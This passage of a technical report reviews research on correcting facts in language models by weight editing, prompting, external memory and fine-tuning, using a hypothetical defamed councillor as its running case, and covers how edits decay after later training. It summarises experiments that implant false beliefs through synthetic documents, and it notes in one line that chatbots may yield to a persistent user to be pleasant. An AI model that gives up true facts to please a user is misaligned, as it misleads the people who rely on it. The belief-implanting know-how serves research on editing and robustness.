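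Paraphrasing the questions reduced success less than letting the model keep writing did. With full answers on Llama-3-8b, ROME's success fell from 69.1% on the original questions to 57.0% on paraphrases, and MEMIT's fell from 64.9% to 56.6%. If Holt's correction behaved like these edits, it would be more likely to fail because the model kept writing than because a resident reworded the question.

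### Denials and true-or-false questions

A small change of wording can also reverse the right answer. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits from each of four test sets. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which it should not complete with "English". On a version of CounterFact, Llama edited with MEMIT produced the new answer for 98.2% of normal prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. On zsRE the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%.

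The paper overstates this result by describing it as a complete collapse on all four test sets. On one of them, Wiki-CounterFact, Llama gave the forbidden answer only 4% to 8% of the time across the nine methods, although fewer of their normal edits worked there. The measure is also ambiguous, because a model completely unaffected by the edit might sometimes write "is not English", which is true according to the old fact.

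In the opposite experiment, Liu and colleagues edited models with negated statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then used the normal prompt, without the "not". Llama edited with MEMIT gave the answer that the edit had denied, such as "English", in 81.5% of CounterFact cases, and in 44% to 84% of cases across the four sets. These results suggest that editing in a denial, such as "Maria Holt is not a fraudster", could strengthen the link between Holt and fraud, even though someone who complains about a false claim will naturally want a denial. It would be safer to edit in what she actually did.

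The same experiments included a fact-checking question, which for Holt would be "True or false: Maria Holt reported the fraud." After being edited with MEMIT, Qwen completed 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts with the new answer but judged only 37.3% of the new statements to be true, which is worse than guessing. A chatbot could therefore call Holt the whistleblower in one answer and deny it in the next.

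An edit probably keeps the original fact out of the model's answers without erasing it, as *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) concludes. The paper reports that a sparse mask, which blocks a small part of the network's computation, could undo edits and recover the original facts. A mask trained on a small set of edits also worked on others. These results support the prediction that a failed correction will tend to bring back the original false claim.

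### Questions that leave out the name

Cao and colleagues tried several harder rewordings. They edited the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, using 120 facts from CounterFact and 120 from RippleEdits, a test set about the consequences of an edit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a question about Holt to illustrate each test. "Fact in the prompt" means in-context editing, which states the new fact before the question. MEGA, their own method, adjusts the model's internal vectors while the model runs, but only when a separate detector classifies the question as being about the edited fact.

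| Test | Example for Maria Holt | ROME | MEMIT | Fact in the prompt | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | "In the invoice affair, Maria Holt was the" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Paraphrase | "What part did Maria Holt play in the invoice affair?" | 81 | 83 | 89 | 91 |
| Another form of the name | "What did Cllr M. Holt do about the invoices?" | 73 | 79 | 5 | 64 |
| Chain of two facts | "What happened to the official Maria Holt reported?" | 20 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
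| Description instead of the name | "What did the councillor for Harbour ward do about the invoices?" | 4 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| Doubtful follow-up (two versions) | "Are you sure? I thought she was convicted." | 3 and 41 | 12 and 54 | 0 and 5 | 100 and 97 |

The first, second and last rows come from CounterFact and the others from RippleEdits. After editing with either ROME or MEMIT, GPT-2 XL did not answer any question that described the subject instead of naming it.

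ROME and MEMIT behave roughly as the overlap calculation predicts. Their edits usually work when a question uses another form of the name, but hardly ever when it identifies the person through a different fact. The edits don't cause every failure, because a small model may also struggle to combine two facts it learned in ordinary training. Pohl and colleagues got similar results on MQuAKE, a test set with chains of up to four facts. GPT-J answered 15.3% of its questions correctly after MEMIT edits and 19.8% with the facts in the prompt, compared with 5.0% before any edit.

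Training on documents affects answers to a wider range of questions. *Believe It or Not* implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those above. One was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then asked about consequences without mentioning the fact, for example what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. Models trained on documents usually answered in line with the implanted fact, and so did models that had it in their prompt. AlphaEdit mostly failed, even though the researchers split each story into many single-sentence edits to suit it. Prompting worked well here, which suggests that its very low scores in the table are partly due to the age and size of Llama 2. A line about Holt in a current chatbot's system prompt should work much better when a question refers to her by description.

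The question "Who was convicted in the fraud?" also leaves out Holt's name, and it asks for the fact in the other direction, which a ROME edit doesn't cover. Training can have the same limitation. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Berglund and colleagues that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The correct answer in Holt's case is the official who went to prison, but a correction about Holt might not mention him. If the model links the council fraud more strongly with her name than with his, it could still answer "Maria Holt". The developer would have to correct what the model says about the fraud as well as what it says about her.

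### Biographies and other languages

A model asked to "Write a biography of Maria Holt" can make errors anywhere in several hundred words. Meng and colleagues looked at longer text after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After one form of fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL wrote in one passage that Curie had developed vaccines, but when the opening words changed, it returned to the old fact and wrote that he had discovered radium. After an edit with ROME, the model kept to the new fact but embellished it, writing that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. An edited model might likewise invent evidence that Holt gave in court, or resolve her complaint but give a colleague grounds for one by naming him or her as someone who supposedly tried to silence her.

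The test sets discussed here are in English, so they don't show whether a correction made in English would hold when someone asks "Hvem er Maria Holt?" in Norwegian. False claims about people like Arve Hjalmar Holmen matter most in the language their neighbours speak. Holt's name is the same in both languages, which should help the edit apply. But ROME computes the edit's new value to make the English word "whistleblower" more likely, and this might not make the Norwegian "varsler" much more likely.

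### Users who insist on the old claim

A resident who remembers the false story may reply, "That's wrong, she was convicted. It was in the paper." The last row of the table suggests that many corrections wouldn't survive this. Fewer than half of the ROME edits held up in either version of the doubt test, and facts in the prompt did worst. MEGA scored almost 100%, but it could have done so by pushing the model towards the same word whenever a question concerns Holt. That would work when the user expresses doubt, but the model might give the same word even after "Maria Holt was not the".

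*Believe It or Not* tested its models under more sustained pressure. In one test, a second language model argued for four turns that the implanted fact was false, pointing out contradictions. In another, the instructions told the edited model that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense. Models trained on documents usually kept the fact in both tests, and in the debates they often tried to persuade the other model. Models that had the fact only in their prompt often gave it up, even though the experimenters had written 20 prompts for each fact and used the most convincing one.

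*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this weakness by training models on documents that agreed with a list of facts in the system prompt. The models believed such facts more than an ordinary model does, but still abandoned them when a user pushed back over several turns. So a model with a line about Holt in its system prompt may answer correctly at first but wrongly by the third answer, and a test with single questions would miss this.

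These debates are a harder test than Holt's situation in one respect, because the implanted facts were false and the opponent could point to real contradictions. A resident who insists that Holt was convicted has no such evidence, and a model with web search could check the claim. But a chatbot may agree with a persistent user to be pleasant, even when the correction is true.

### Models that reason before answering

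Many chatbots write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This could help a correction if the reasoning includes the point that a conviction would have cost Holt her seat, or hurt it if the reasoning brings up the old association with fraud. *Believe It or Not* tested six implanted facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model trained on documents about them. The experimenters told the model to question its knowledge and varied the length of its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one example, the model's reasoning mentioned both 350°F and 450°F and identified 350°F as common advice, but the model still chose 450°F.

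When the model reached an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed that answer, whether it was true or false. So if the model first recalls the fraud conviction when asked about Holt, further reasoning probably won't correct its answer. The experiment used only document training and a limit of 1,200 tokens, which is short by current standards. It therefore provides little evidence about how well a ROME or MEMIT edit would work in a model that reasons at length.

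### Better editors and better training prompts

Editing researchers can fairly reply that many of the poor results come from older methods. In *MetaKE*, Liu, Gao and Wu (2026) noticed that the constraints protecting a model's existing knowledge block some edits more than others. Their method simulates each edit first and adjusts its target accordingly. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 (8B), it reached 98.0% paraphrase success on CounterFact and 92.5% on zsRE, compared with 86.2% and 88.4% for AlphaEdit and 63.9% and 31.4% for MEMIT. *SUIT* (2025) reports that its edits also hold up better than those of earlier methods when other text comes before the question.

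These are real improvements on the standard tests, but a method can do well on them and still fail on other wordings. For example, in the negation experiments, Llama edited with AlphaEdit gave the forbidden answer to 73.1% of the CounterFact prompts.

Newer methods can edit whole passages, which would suit correcting a biography better than editing a one-line fact. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, made 500 of these passage edits to Llama 3 (8B), one after another, and measured how closely the model's answers matched the intended text in meaning. Rewording the questions barely changed the similarity score on one test set (76.2 for the original questions, 75.8 for paraphrases), but lowered it from 78.5 to 53.9 on a long-form version of CounterFact. The strongest competing method scored only 43.8 on the CounterFact paraphrases. Similarity is a risky measure for defamation, because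 a biography of Holt could match the intended text almost word for word and still say that she "committed" the fraud instead of "reported" it.

Changing the training examples can greatly raise paraphrase scores, but it sometimes causes edits to affect other subjects. MEND learns how to edit from practice cases, and Meng and colleagues compared its standard version with one trained on CounterFact. On GPT-2 XL, paraphrase success rose from 65.4% to 97.0%, but specificity fell from 37.9% to 5.5% because the retrained editor applied the new answer to nearly every subject. If it were used to edit a model's answer about Holt, it might also cause the model to describe most of the other council members as whistleblowers. In *Believe It or Not*, training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of the same description, which suggests that a developer should vary the situations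 in which the fact appears as well as the wording.

### Famous subjects and false facts

Most of these experiments replace a well-known truth with a falsehood. Holt needs the opposite, a true statement about an obscure person in place of a false one. This probably makes her correction easier in some ways. Training data contains a great deal of text implying that Danielle Darrieux spoke French, all of which works against the edit. It contains little about Holt, and the accurate articles support the correction. *Believe It or Not* found that plausible implanted facts held up much better than absurd ones. Its closest parallels to Holt's case are invented recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league, and document training implanted these well. In a smaller model, a test meant to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements by the model's internal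 representations missed three out of five of them.

CounterFact also can't reveal some problems that arise when the person is obscure. It compares the new answer with one known old answer, but a model that is guessing about Holt may call her a fraudster in one reply and an embezzler in another. An edit could make the new answer much more likely than "fraudster" and leave "embezzler" as likely as before. The model may also represent a rare name poorly, in which case an edit to Holt could affect other people with similar names more than an edit to a celebrity would. CounterFact doesn't test for this, because its neighbours share the old answer with the edited subject, such as an employer's location, but not necessarily a similar name.

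Yang and colleagues avoid the first problem by correcting errors the models actually made. But their questions are mostly about public facts, and none of the work described here tests damaging claims about private individuals. Yang and colleagues also had each model always choose the most probable next word. A false claim that appears in one answer out of ten, which would be a serious failure for Holt, could therefore go unnoticed.

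## Experiments on training after the correction

Suppose a developer edits a model so that it describes Maria Holt as the councillor who reported the fraud, and a month later trains it to write better computer code, using data that has nothing to do with Holt. Two groups of researchers have tested edits in this situation, and both found that fine-tuning can undo a large share of them. The share lost ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending on the model, the editing method and how much the later training changes the model. Compression and further edits can also undo corrections.

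### Fine-tuning on unrelated questions

In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested edits to open models before and after fine-tuning. (This is an earlier version of the paper that found that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's.) They used AlphaEdit or MEMIT to make 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits from zsRE or CounterFact, and then trained the models on 170,000 commonsense reasoning questions. The main results cover GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2.

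The experiments compared three kinds of training. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices, called adapters, whose output is added to that of the frozen weights. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

At one extreme, GPT-J's efficacy on zsRE after 1,000 MEMIT edits fell only from 99.1% to 98.7% with full fine-tuning. At the other, Llama 2's efficacy after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits fell from 93.2% to 50.5% with LoRA fine-tuning. An unedited Llama 2 scored 46.9% after the same training, because most zsRE answers are true and a model gets some of them right without editing. The edits had raised the model's score by 47.6 points, and only 3.5 points of that gain remained.

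The table shows the same comparison for other cases with 1,000 zsRE edits. The last column is the edited model's lead over the unedited model after fine-tuning, divided by its lead before fine-tuning.

| Model, editor and fine-tuning | Edited model, before and after fine-tuning (%) | Unedited model, before and after (%) | Share of the gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT, full | 99.1 → 98.7 | 23.5 → 22.7 | all |
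| GPT-J, MEMIT, LoRA | 99.1 → 84.5 | 23.5 → 23.4 | 81% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit, LoRA | 93.1 → 54.5 | 32.8 → 32.7 | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT, LoRA | 77.9 → 43.5 | 32.8 → 32.7 | 24% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit, LoRA | 93.2 → 50.5 | 45.6 → 46.9 | 7% |

The edits in the top row may have survived simply because full fine-tuning taught GPT-J very little. Afterwards, the edited model answered 40.9% of the commonsense test questions correctly, compared with about 35% for guessing. LoRA taught it more (54.7% correct) and reduced efficacy by 14.6 points.

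For Llama 2, there is strong evidence that AlphaEdit's edits are easier to erase than MEMIT's. After 100 zsRE edits, LoRA fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's score from 93.3% to 58.0%, and MEMIT's only from 86.0% to 76.3%. But on GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit kept more of its gain than MEMIT did, so a developer should test its own model before choosing between the two methods on this basis.

Some of the paper's figures are unreliable. It describes the fall from 93.2% to 50.5% as the largest, but its tables contain larger ones, such as 97.2% to 18.0% for GPT-2 XL with 100 AlphaEdit edits after full fine-tuning. All three scores for that model match those of a GPT-2 XL fine-tuned without edits, so either the training removed every trace of the edits or someone copied the wrong numbers. The main results for 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 on CounterFact also repeat the zsRE figures. An appendix gives more plausible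 ones, which fall from 100% to 94% with LoRA and to 47.6% with full fine-tuning.

The losses are more serious when the questions are reworded. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, Llama 2 had a paraphrase success of 67.8%. LoRA training reduced this to 42.5%, barely above the 40.6% of an unedited model with the same training, while efficacy on the exact prompts was still 52.4%. If Holt's correction behaved like these edits, a developer who retested only the original prompt could believe that about half of its corrections had survived, even though almost none still helped with other wordings.

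Cloud companies offer LoRA to customers who want to adapt a model to their own work, so a bank or a newspaper could unknowingly weaken Holt's correction in its own version while the developer's chatbot still answers correctly. LoRA leaves the edited weights unchanged and adds an adapter's output to theirs, so removing the adapter should restore the correction.

### Counting the edits that flip

An average score can stay the same while individual corrections fail. Suppose a developer has made 1,000 corrections, of which 900 work. Fine-tuning breaks 80 of these, and by chance 80 of the 100 that never worked begin to work. The score is 90% both before and after, but 80 people who had a working correction no longer do. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the edit flip ratio:

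edit flip ratio = edits that worked before fine-tuning but fail after it ÷ edits that worked before fine-tuning

In the example, it is 80/900, or about 9%. Some edits begin to work only after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning raised the zsRE score of GPT-2 XL with 1,000 MEMIT edits from 77.9% to 81.2%, which is only possible if some answers improved.

The paper reports that the flip ratio is mostly correlated with the fall in the average score, but its numbers don't support this well. If every edit works before fine-tuning, none can start to work later, so the flip ratio must equal the fall in the score. For 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J from CounterFact, the score fell from 100% to 99%, yet the reported flip ratio was 8.1%. In another case, the score fell by 66 points, but the reported flip ratio was zero.

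On zsRE, the score requires the new answer to be the most probable one, while the flip ratio counts an edit as lost only if the new answer becomes less probable than the old one. With 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA lowered the score by 14.6 points, but the flip ratio was only 5.5%. This may mean that in many of the failures a third answer had become more probable than both the new and the old one.

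The researchers examined individual edits by hand and found four outcomes. A stable edit works before and after fine-tuning. For example, the model kept saying that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English. An erased edit works only before fine-tuning. One such edit made the model place the television series *Savdhaan India* in Poland, but after fine-tuning the model placed it in India again. An emergent edit works only after fine-tuning, and an impossible one never works. One impossible edit was meant to change a man's date of birth to 12 May 1977, but the model gave 1 May both before and after fine-tuning.

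The stable edits tended to have common words as their new answers, such as "English", "Islam" and "piano", while the erased edits tended to have rarer words, such as "Lecanorales", an order of lichens. This pattern comes from selected examples, and the paper doesn't measure its strength. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning shifts a model towards words it already produces often. A developer could test whether "reported the fraud" lasts longer than "whistleblower" as the answer in Holt's correction.

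### Edits compared with facts the model already knew

Fine-tuning can damage any knowledge in a model, so the loss of an edit is stronger evidence that edits are fragile if facts from ordinary training survive. Wen and Zhang (2025) compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that the model already knew in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They took both sets from CounterFact and used only facts of which the model was fairly sure at the start, with the right answer at least 10 percentage points more probable than the next most likely word.

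They edited GPT-2 XL with four methods. ROME, ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer and MALMEN, which trains a network to make edits much as MEND does, each changed one fact at a time. MEMIT changed ten. Each edited model then went through one of four kinds of further training:

- general web text, from a set of 60,000 examples
- 3,000 factual statements in the same format as the edits
- 25,000 film reviews, which the model learned to classify as positive or negative
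- 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers

The researchers removed training texts that shared keywords with the test facts, so the new data could neither contradict nor repeat an edit. They also stopped each kind of training at a fixed level of performance, which avoids the problem with GPT-J above, where one method had learned much more than another.

The edited facts were generally easier to lose. The effect also appeared in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 after training on instructions:

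| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Already known facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 83% |
| MALMEN | 82% | 82% |

With only 50 edited facts, each of those percentages could easily be off by ten points or more. The gap for ROME is far too large to be explained by an error of that size. But MALMEN's apparent tie could hide a real difference, and its edits held up less well than known facts when GPT-2 XL was trained on statements in the format of the edits.

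The comparison is slightly biased towards the known facts. The edits had already made the model lose about a fifth of them before fine-tuning began. Wen and Zhang measured almost no further loss during fine-tuning, but the facts most likely to be lost may already have been gone. Fine-tuning an unedited model also left it with about 80% of the known facts, which fits this explanation.

The format of the later training affected which edits lasted. ROME's edits survived best when the model was trained on more statements in a similar form, but they were among the least durable when it was trained on web text, film reviews and instructions. The researchers suggest that ROME ties a fact closely to the sentence pattern used for the edit. A company's routine updates consist mostly of conversations, documents and code, so they would be more like the training that erased ROME's edits.

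A high probability before fine-tuning didn't protect an edit. GPT-2 XL gave the edited answers a probability above 99%, compared with around 60% for the answers it had already learned, but fine-tuning erased more of the edited ones. A developer therefore can't conclude that Holt's correction will last just because the model gives it a high probability right after the edit. Wen and Zhang think the previously learned facts last longer because they appeared in many different sentences in the training data, while an edit depends on one pattern in one or a few layers. If so, training on varied documents about Holt should give a more durable correction than a one-line edit, though Wen and Zhang didn't test this.

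### What replaces a lost correction

The overlap calculation earlier in this report predicted that a weakened correction would let the original false claim return. These experiments mostly contradict that prediction. Wen and Zhang used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL that Apple, not Microsoft, developed Windows Mobile 6.5, and then trained it on web text. They recorded the most probable next words along the way:

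| Stage | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After 0.4 passes through the training data | Apple 30%, Intel 18% |
| After 0.8 passes | Intel 18%, Apple 13% |
| After 2 passes | Intel 25%, Nokia 15% |

Before the model had gone through the training data once, the edit was no longer its top answer. The model settled on another technology company instead of returning to Microsoft. Across all 50 facts, related words generally replaced the lost edits, and the original answers stayed improbable. Cheng and colleagues describe similar cases, such as one in which an edit changed an engraver's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, but the model's answer ended up as London.

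The calculation was probably wrong because it considered only two possible answers. When ROME makes "Apple" almost certain, it also makes "Microsoft" less likely and may raise the probability of technology companies in general. If fine-tuning then removes most of the specific push towards "Apple", the remaining effect could still keep "Microsoft" unlikely without keeping "Apple" the most likely answer.

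A failed correction might therefore lead the model to call Holt "the defendant", "the treasurer" or "an embezzler". A developer who searches its answers only for "fraudster" would think the correction still worked. Some edits do revert, as the *Savdhaan India* edit did, so the developer also needs to check for the original claim.

### Freezing the edited layers

If fine-tuning erases an edit by changing the layer that holds it, a developer could protect the edit by freezing that layer. Wen and Zhang tried this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers after layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. The fewer layers they trained, the more edits survived, and when they trained only the layers after layer 40, the edited facts lasted as well as facts already in the model. In another test, they edited layer 10 and trained a window of five layers at a time. Training damaged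 the edits most when the window was centred on layer 10.

Cheng and colleagues got the opposite result. They edited layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 4 to 8 in Llama 2, then trained only those layers, only the other layers, or the whole model. The table shows efficacy after training with DoRA.

| Edits | Before training | All layers trained | Only edited layers trained | Only other layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
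| GPT-J, 100 zsRE edits by MEMIT | 99.1% | 89.9% | 95.8% | 86.4% |
| "Llama 2", 1,000 CounterFact edits by AlphaEdit | 100% | 90.6% | 57.8% | 60.3% |

In both cases, training only the other layers removed more edits than training the whole model. The paper's introduction recommends freezing the edited layers, but its results section says that freezing them doesn't help. "Llama 2" is in quotation marks because the scores in that row that can be checked match the paper's figures for GPT-2 XL. If they do come from GPT-2 XL, a difference between models is less likely to explain the disagreement, since Wen and Zhang also used that model.

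A better explanation is that the two groups froze different layers. An edit depends on the key that reaches the edited layer, and the earlier layers determine that key. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after the 10th, the edited layer and everything before it stayed the same. Holt's key would therefore not have changed, and the edited layer would have produced exactly the value the edit had given it. Cheng and colleagues also trained the layers before the edited ones, so the keys could change. The later layers matter too, because they turn the value into words. This fits the finding that edits lasted longer when Wen and Zhang froze more of the later layers, even though the edited layer was frozen every time.

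Other differences between the studies could contribute. Wen and Zhang made one edit at a time with ROME or single-layer fine-tuning, while Cheng and colleagues made 100 or more with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Training fewer layers may also force each trained layer to change more to learn the same task. A direct test would use one set of edits to compare freezing every layer up to the last edited one with freezing only the edited layers.

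In either case, freezing leaves the model with fewer weights for learning new things, and Wen and Zhang point out that it can't work once edits occupy all the layers. Few developers would give up most of a model's capacity to improve in order to protect corrections they could make again afterwards.

Wen and Zhang also compared edits to different early layers of GPT-2 XL and found that they lasted about equally well. This only partly answers the earlier question of whether an edit lasts longer where causal tracing locates the fact, because most of the layers they tested come before the region around layers 15 to 18 that tracing identified.

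### Compression and unlearning

A developer may also compress the model after correcting it. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* tested this on Llama 3 (8B) with batches of 50 zsRE edits, made by MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA. The researchers compressed the model either by pruning its weights, with Wanda or SparseGPT, or by quantizing them, with AWQ or GPTQ. They ran each combination of editing and compression methods in both orders.

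The table gives the score on the exact edit prompts, with the better order first. The pruning methods removed a quarter of the weights, and the other methods stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

| Compression | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 95 or 71 | 99 or 96 | 95 or 87 |
| SparseGPT | 91 or 87 | 99 or 96 | 86 or 85 |
| AWQ | 93 or 92 | 99 or 95 | 100 or 92 |
| GPTQ | 84 or 81 | 79 or 43 | 58 or 21 |

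Storing a model at 4 bits can leave most corrections intact or destroy most of them, depending on the method. Stronger compression did more damage, and losses from quantization were steepest between 4 and 2 bits. Compressing before editing generally worked better with pruning and AWQ, but editing first worked better with GPTQ. Unless developers repeat the correction on the compressed model, correcting the full model and then shrinking it for phones means editing first, which is usually the worse order for pruning.

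Companies normally check a compressed model with general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which could easily miss damage to the corrections. Whether MEMIT or Wanda was applied first changed the score for the edits by 24 points but barely changed the score on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test. Fifty corrections are too few to affect a score that covers so much general knowledge.

Unlearning another person's data at their request could also damage Holt's edit. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* tested a similar combination, pairing edits with the unlearning of dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking. When the unlearning method was gradient difference, MEMIT's score was 93 in the better order of editing and unlearning and 53 in the worse one. With RMU, which disturbs the model's internal representations of the unwanted topic, the score was 96 or above in both orders. Erasure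 requests about people could interfere more with corrections, because the facts involved would be more alike.

### When other corrections accumulate

If the developer of a popular chatbot edits the weights each time someone complains, every later edit slightly disturbs the earlier ones. In the toy case used earlier, an unrelated edit as strong as Holt's would shift the balance between "whistleblower" and "fraudster" by about 0.08 points in a random direction. Random shifts partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of their number. After 2,000 edits, the combined shift would be about 3.5 points, nearly enough to cancel the 4-point lead that Holt's correction had on its own prompt. Real keys are more alike than random ones, so the disturbance would be larger in a real model.

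Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a sharper breakdown in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. The edits and the model's general abilities held up for about ten rounds, then deteriorated quickly, and both had almost entirely collapsed by the last round. At that point the model would have lost Holt's correction and much of its ability to answer anything.

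To explain the collapse, the researchers split each weight matrix W into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part detects one direction vᵢ in the input and writes one direction uᵢ to the output with strength σᵢ. When the researchers kept only the strongest parts, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model retained about 63% of its original performance on a set of language tests. Random changes to the strongest parts also did far more harm than equally large changes to the weak ones. As the MEMIT edits accumulated, the strongest directions rotated, and by round 20 they were nearly at right angles to where they had started.

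The same paper proposes REVIVE, a filter that works with existing editors. It expresses each edit in terms of the original matrix's directions and deletes every component that reads from or writes to one of the strongest, so the edit can change only the weaker parts of the matrix. With this filter, MEMIT's efficacy on zsRE was still 83.5% after 10,000 edits to Llama 3. However, REVIVE was designed to protect the model from damage by edits, and it's unclear whether edits confined to weak directions would also survive fine-tuning. AlphaEdit confines its edits to little-used directions for a similar reason, and its edits to Llama 2 were easy to erase.

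Results can be worse with real facts that arrive over time. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit, a test of 506,035 questions and answers in eight batches. They drew these from changes made between February and July 2024 to Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. On Llama 2, ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which is designed for long series of edits and stores changed weights separately, avoided this breakdown, but its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates.

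The 10,000 MEMIT edits described earlier avoided these failures because they went into the model together, which let MEMIT calculate one change that suited all of them. A developer who wants to use weight edits could keep the original weights, add each new complaint to its list and regularly apply the whole list to those weights as a single batch. Holt's correction would then be made again with each batch, so it wouldn't have to survive later edits.

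### Corrections kept outside the weights

Thede and colleagues also stored the 506,035 updates in a searchable memory. Retrieving the two most similar entries for each question worked far better than any editing method. On average across five models of about 7 or 8 billion weights, this approach correctly answered almost all of the stored questions, 78.6% of reworded questions, and 66.2% of questions written in the style of characters such as a pirate or a detective. Answering took at most twice as long.

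As the memory filled up, the search found the right entry less often for reworded questions about older updates. Holt's correction could therefore fade for some users as other people's corrections crowd it out of the search results, even though nobody has changed it. The memory also helped little when a question required two stored facts but left out the name that linked them. The search found both facts only 10% of the time. A question about "the councillor for Harbour ward" might fail this way if the memory stores her name and ward in one entry and what she did in another.

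A more selective memory can reduce some of these errors. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026), a small model decides whether each retrieved correction is relevant, as in SERAC. When a correction does apply, the method, LightEdit, lowers the probability of the first word of the old answer. For a long series of CounterFact edits, the results were:

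| Method | Exact prompt | Reworded prompt | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 71% | 64% | 53% |
| LightEdit | 99.7% | 81% | 98% |

AlphaEdit kept most of its edits but changed almost half of the unrelated answers. In a chatbot that answers questions about millions of people, those changes would cause far more complaints than the edits resolved. LightEdit must be given the old answer to suppress it. This is easy when a model's output always describes Holt as a fraudster, but harder when each output contains a different made-up crime.

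If a developer wants the corrections in the model's weights, the WikiBigEdit results favour ordinary fine-tuning with an added step to limit forgetting. Thede and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on each batch of updates in turn. With plain LoRA, the model started to forget after about 100,000 updates, and its accuracy eventually fell to or below that of the unedited model. When they instead blended each new adapter with the earlier ones, giving the new one a weight of 0.25, the model lost little of what it had learned and sometimes became better at earlier updates. It learned more slowly at first, so a complainant might wait longer for a lasting correction.

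Fine-tuning the main model wouldn't change a correction stored in an external memory, but it could change how readily the model follows a correction placed in its prompt. These experiments added to the memory without otherwise retraining the model, so a developer would need to test that effect separately.

### How close this is to a commercial update

The largest model in any of these experiments had about 9 billion weights, and the main fine-tuning results come from models released between 2019 and 2024. The edits don't always work on newer models, even before any fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues also tried MEMIT on an 8-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. After only 100 zsRE edits, efficacy was between 28% and 31%, compared with 25% for the unedited model, so they didn't fine-tune it.

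The later training was also light. Cheng and colleagues used two or three passes through 170,000 short questions, and Wen and Zhang used at most 100,000 examples. A commercial developer may continue pretraining on far more text, train the model on a wide range of tasks and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. Wen and Zhang's training on web text resembles continued pretraining on a small scale, but none of the experiments used reinforcement learning. An edit is more likely to disappear with more training, so the losses in a real update could well be larger, although big models might be able to learn new tasks with smaller changes to the weights that hold a correction.

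Wen and Zhang removed related text from their training data, but an update to a commercial model could include new articles about Maria Holt. Accurate articles would reinforce her correction, but one that repeats the false story could undo it much faster than unrelated training does.

Edits can also make later training less effective. In 122 of 144 comparisons by Cheng and colleagues, an edited model did worse on the commonsense tests after fine-tuning than an unedited model with the same training. In the worst case, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits reduced Llama 2's average score from 79.9% to 36.1%. A company that saw a loss like that would probably remove the edits before training and, if it still had a record of them, reapply them afterwards.

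## Experiments on making a model forget a person

Developers often respond to a complaint by offering to remove a person's data from a chatbot's answers instead of correcting it. Removal can look simpler because nobody has to establish what Maria Holt did. The large literature on removal, or "unlearning", grew out of the right to erasure in European data protection law. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers since 2021. This work is also relevant to corrections, because unlearning and knowledge editing both try to change a small part of what a model has learned, and further training and compression can undo both.

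### What counts as forgetting

Researchers divide the training data into a forget set, which the model should unlearn, and a retain set, which is everything else. Ideal unlearning would produce a model that behaves like one trained only on the retain set. Most methods approximate this by adjusting the existing weights.

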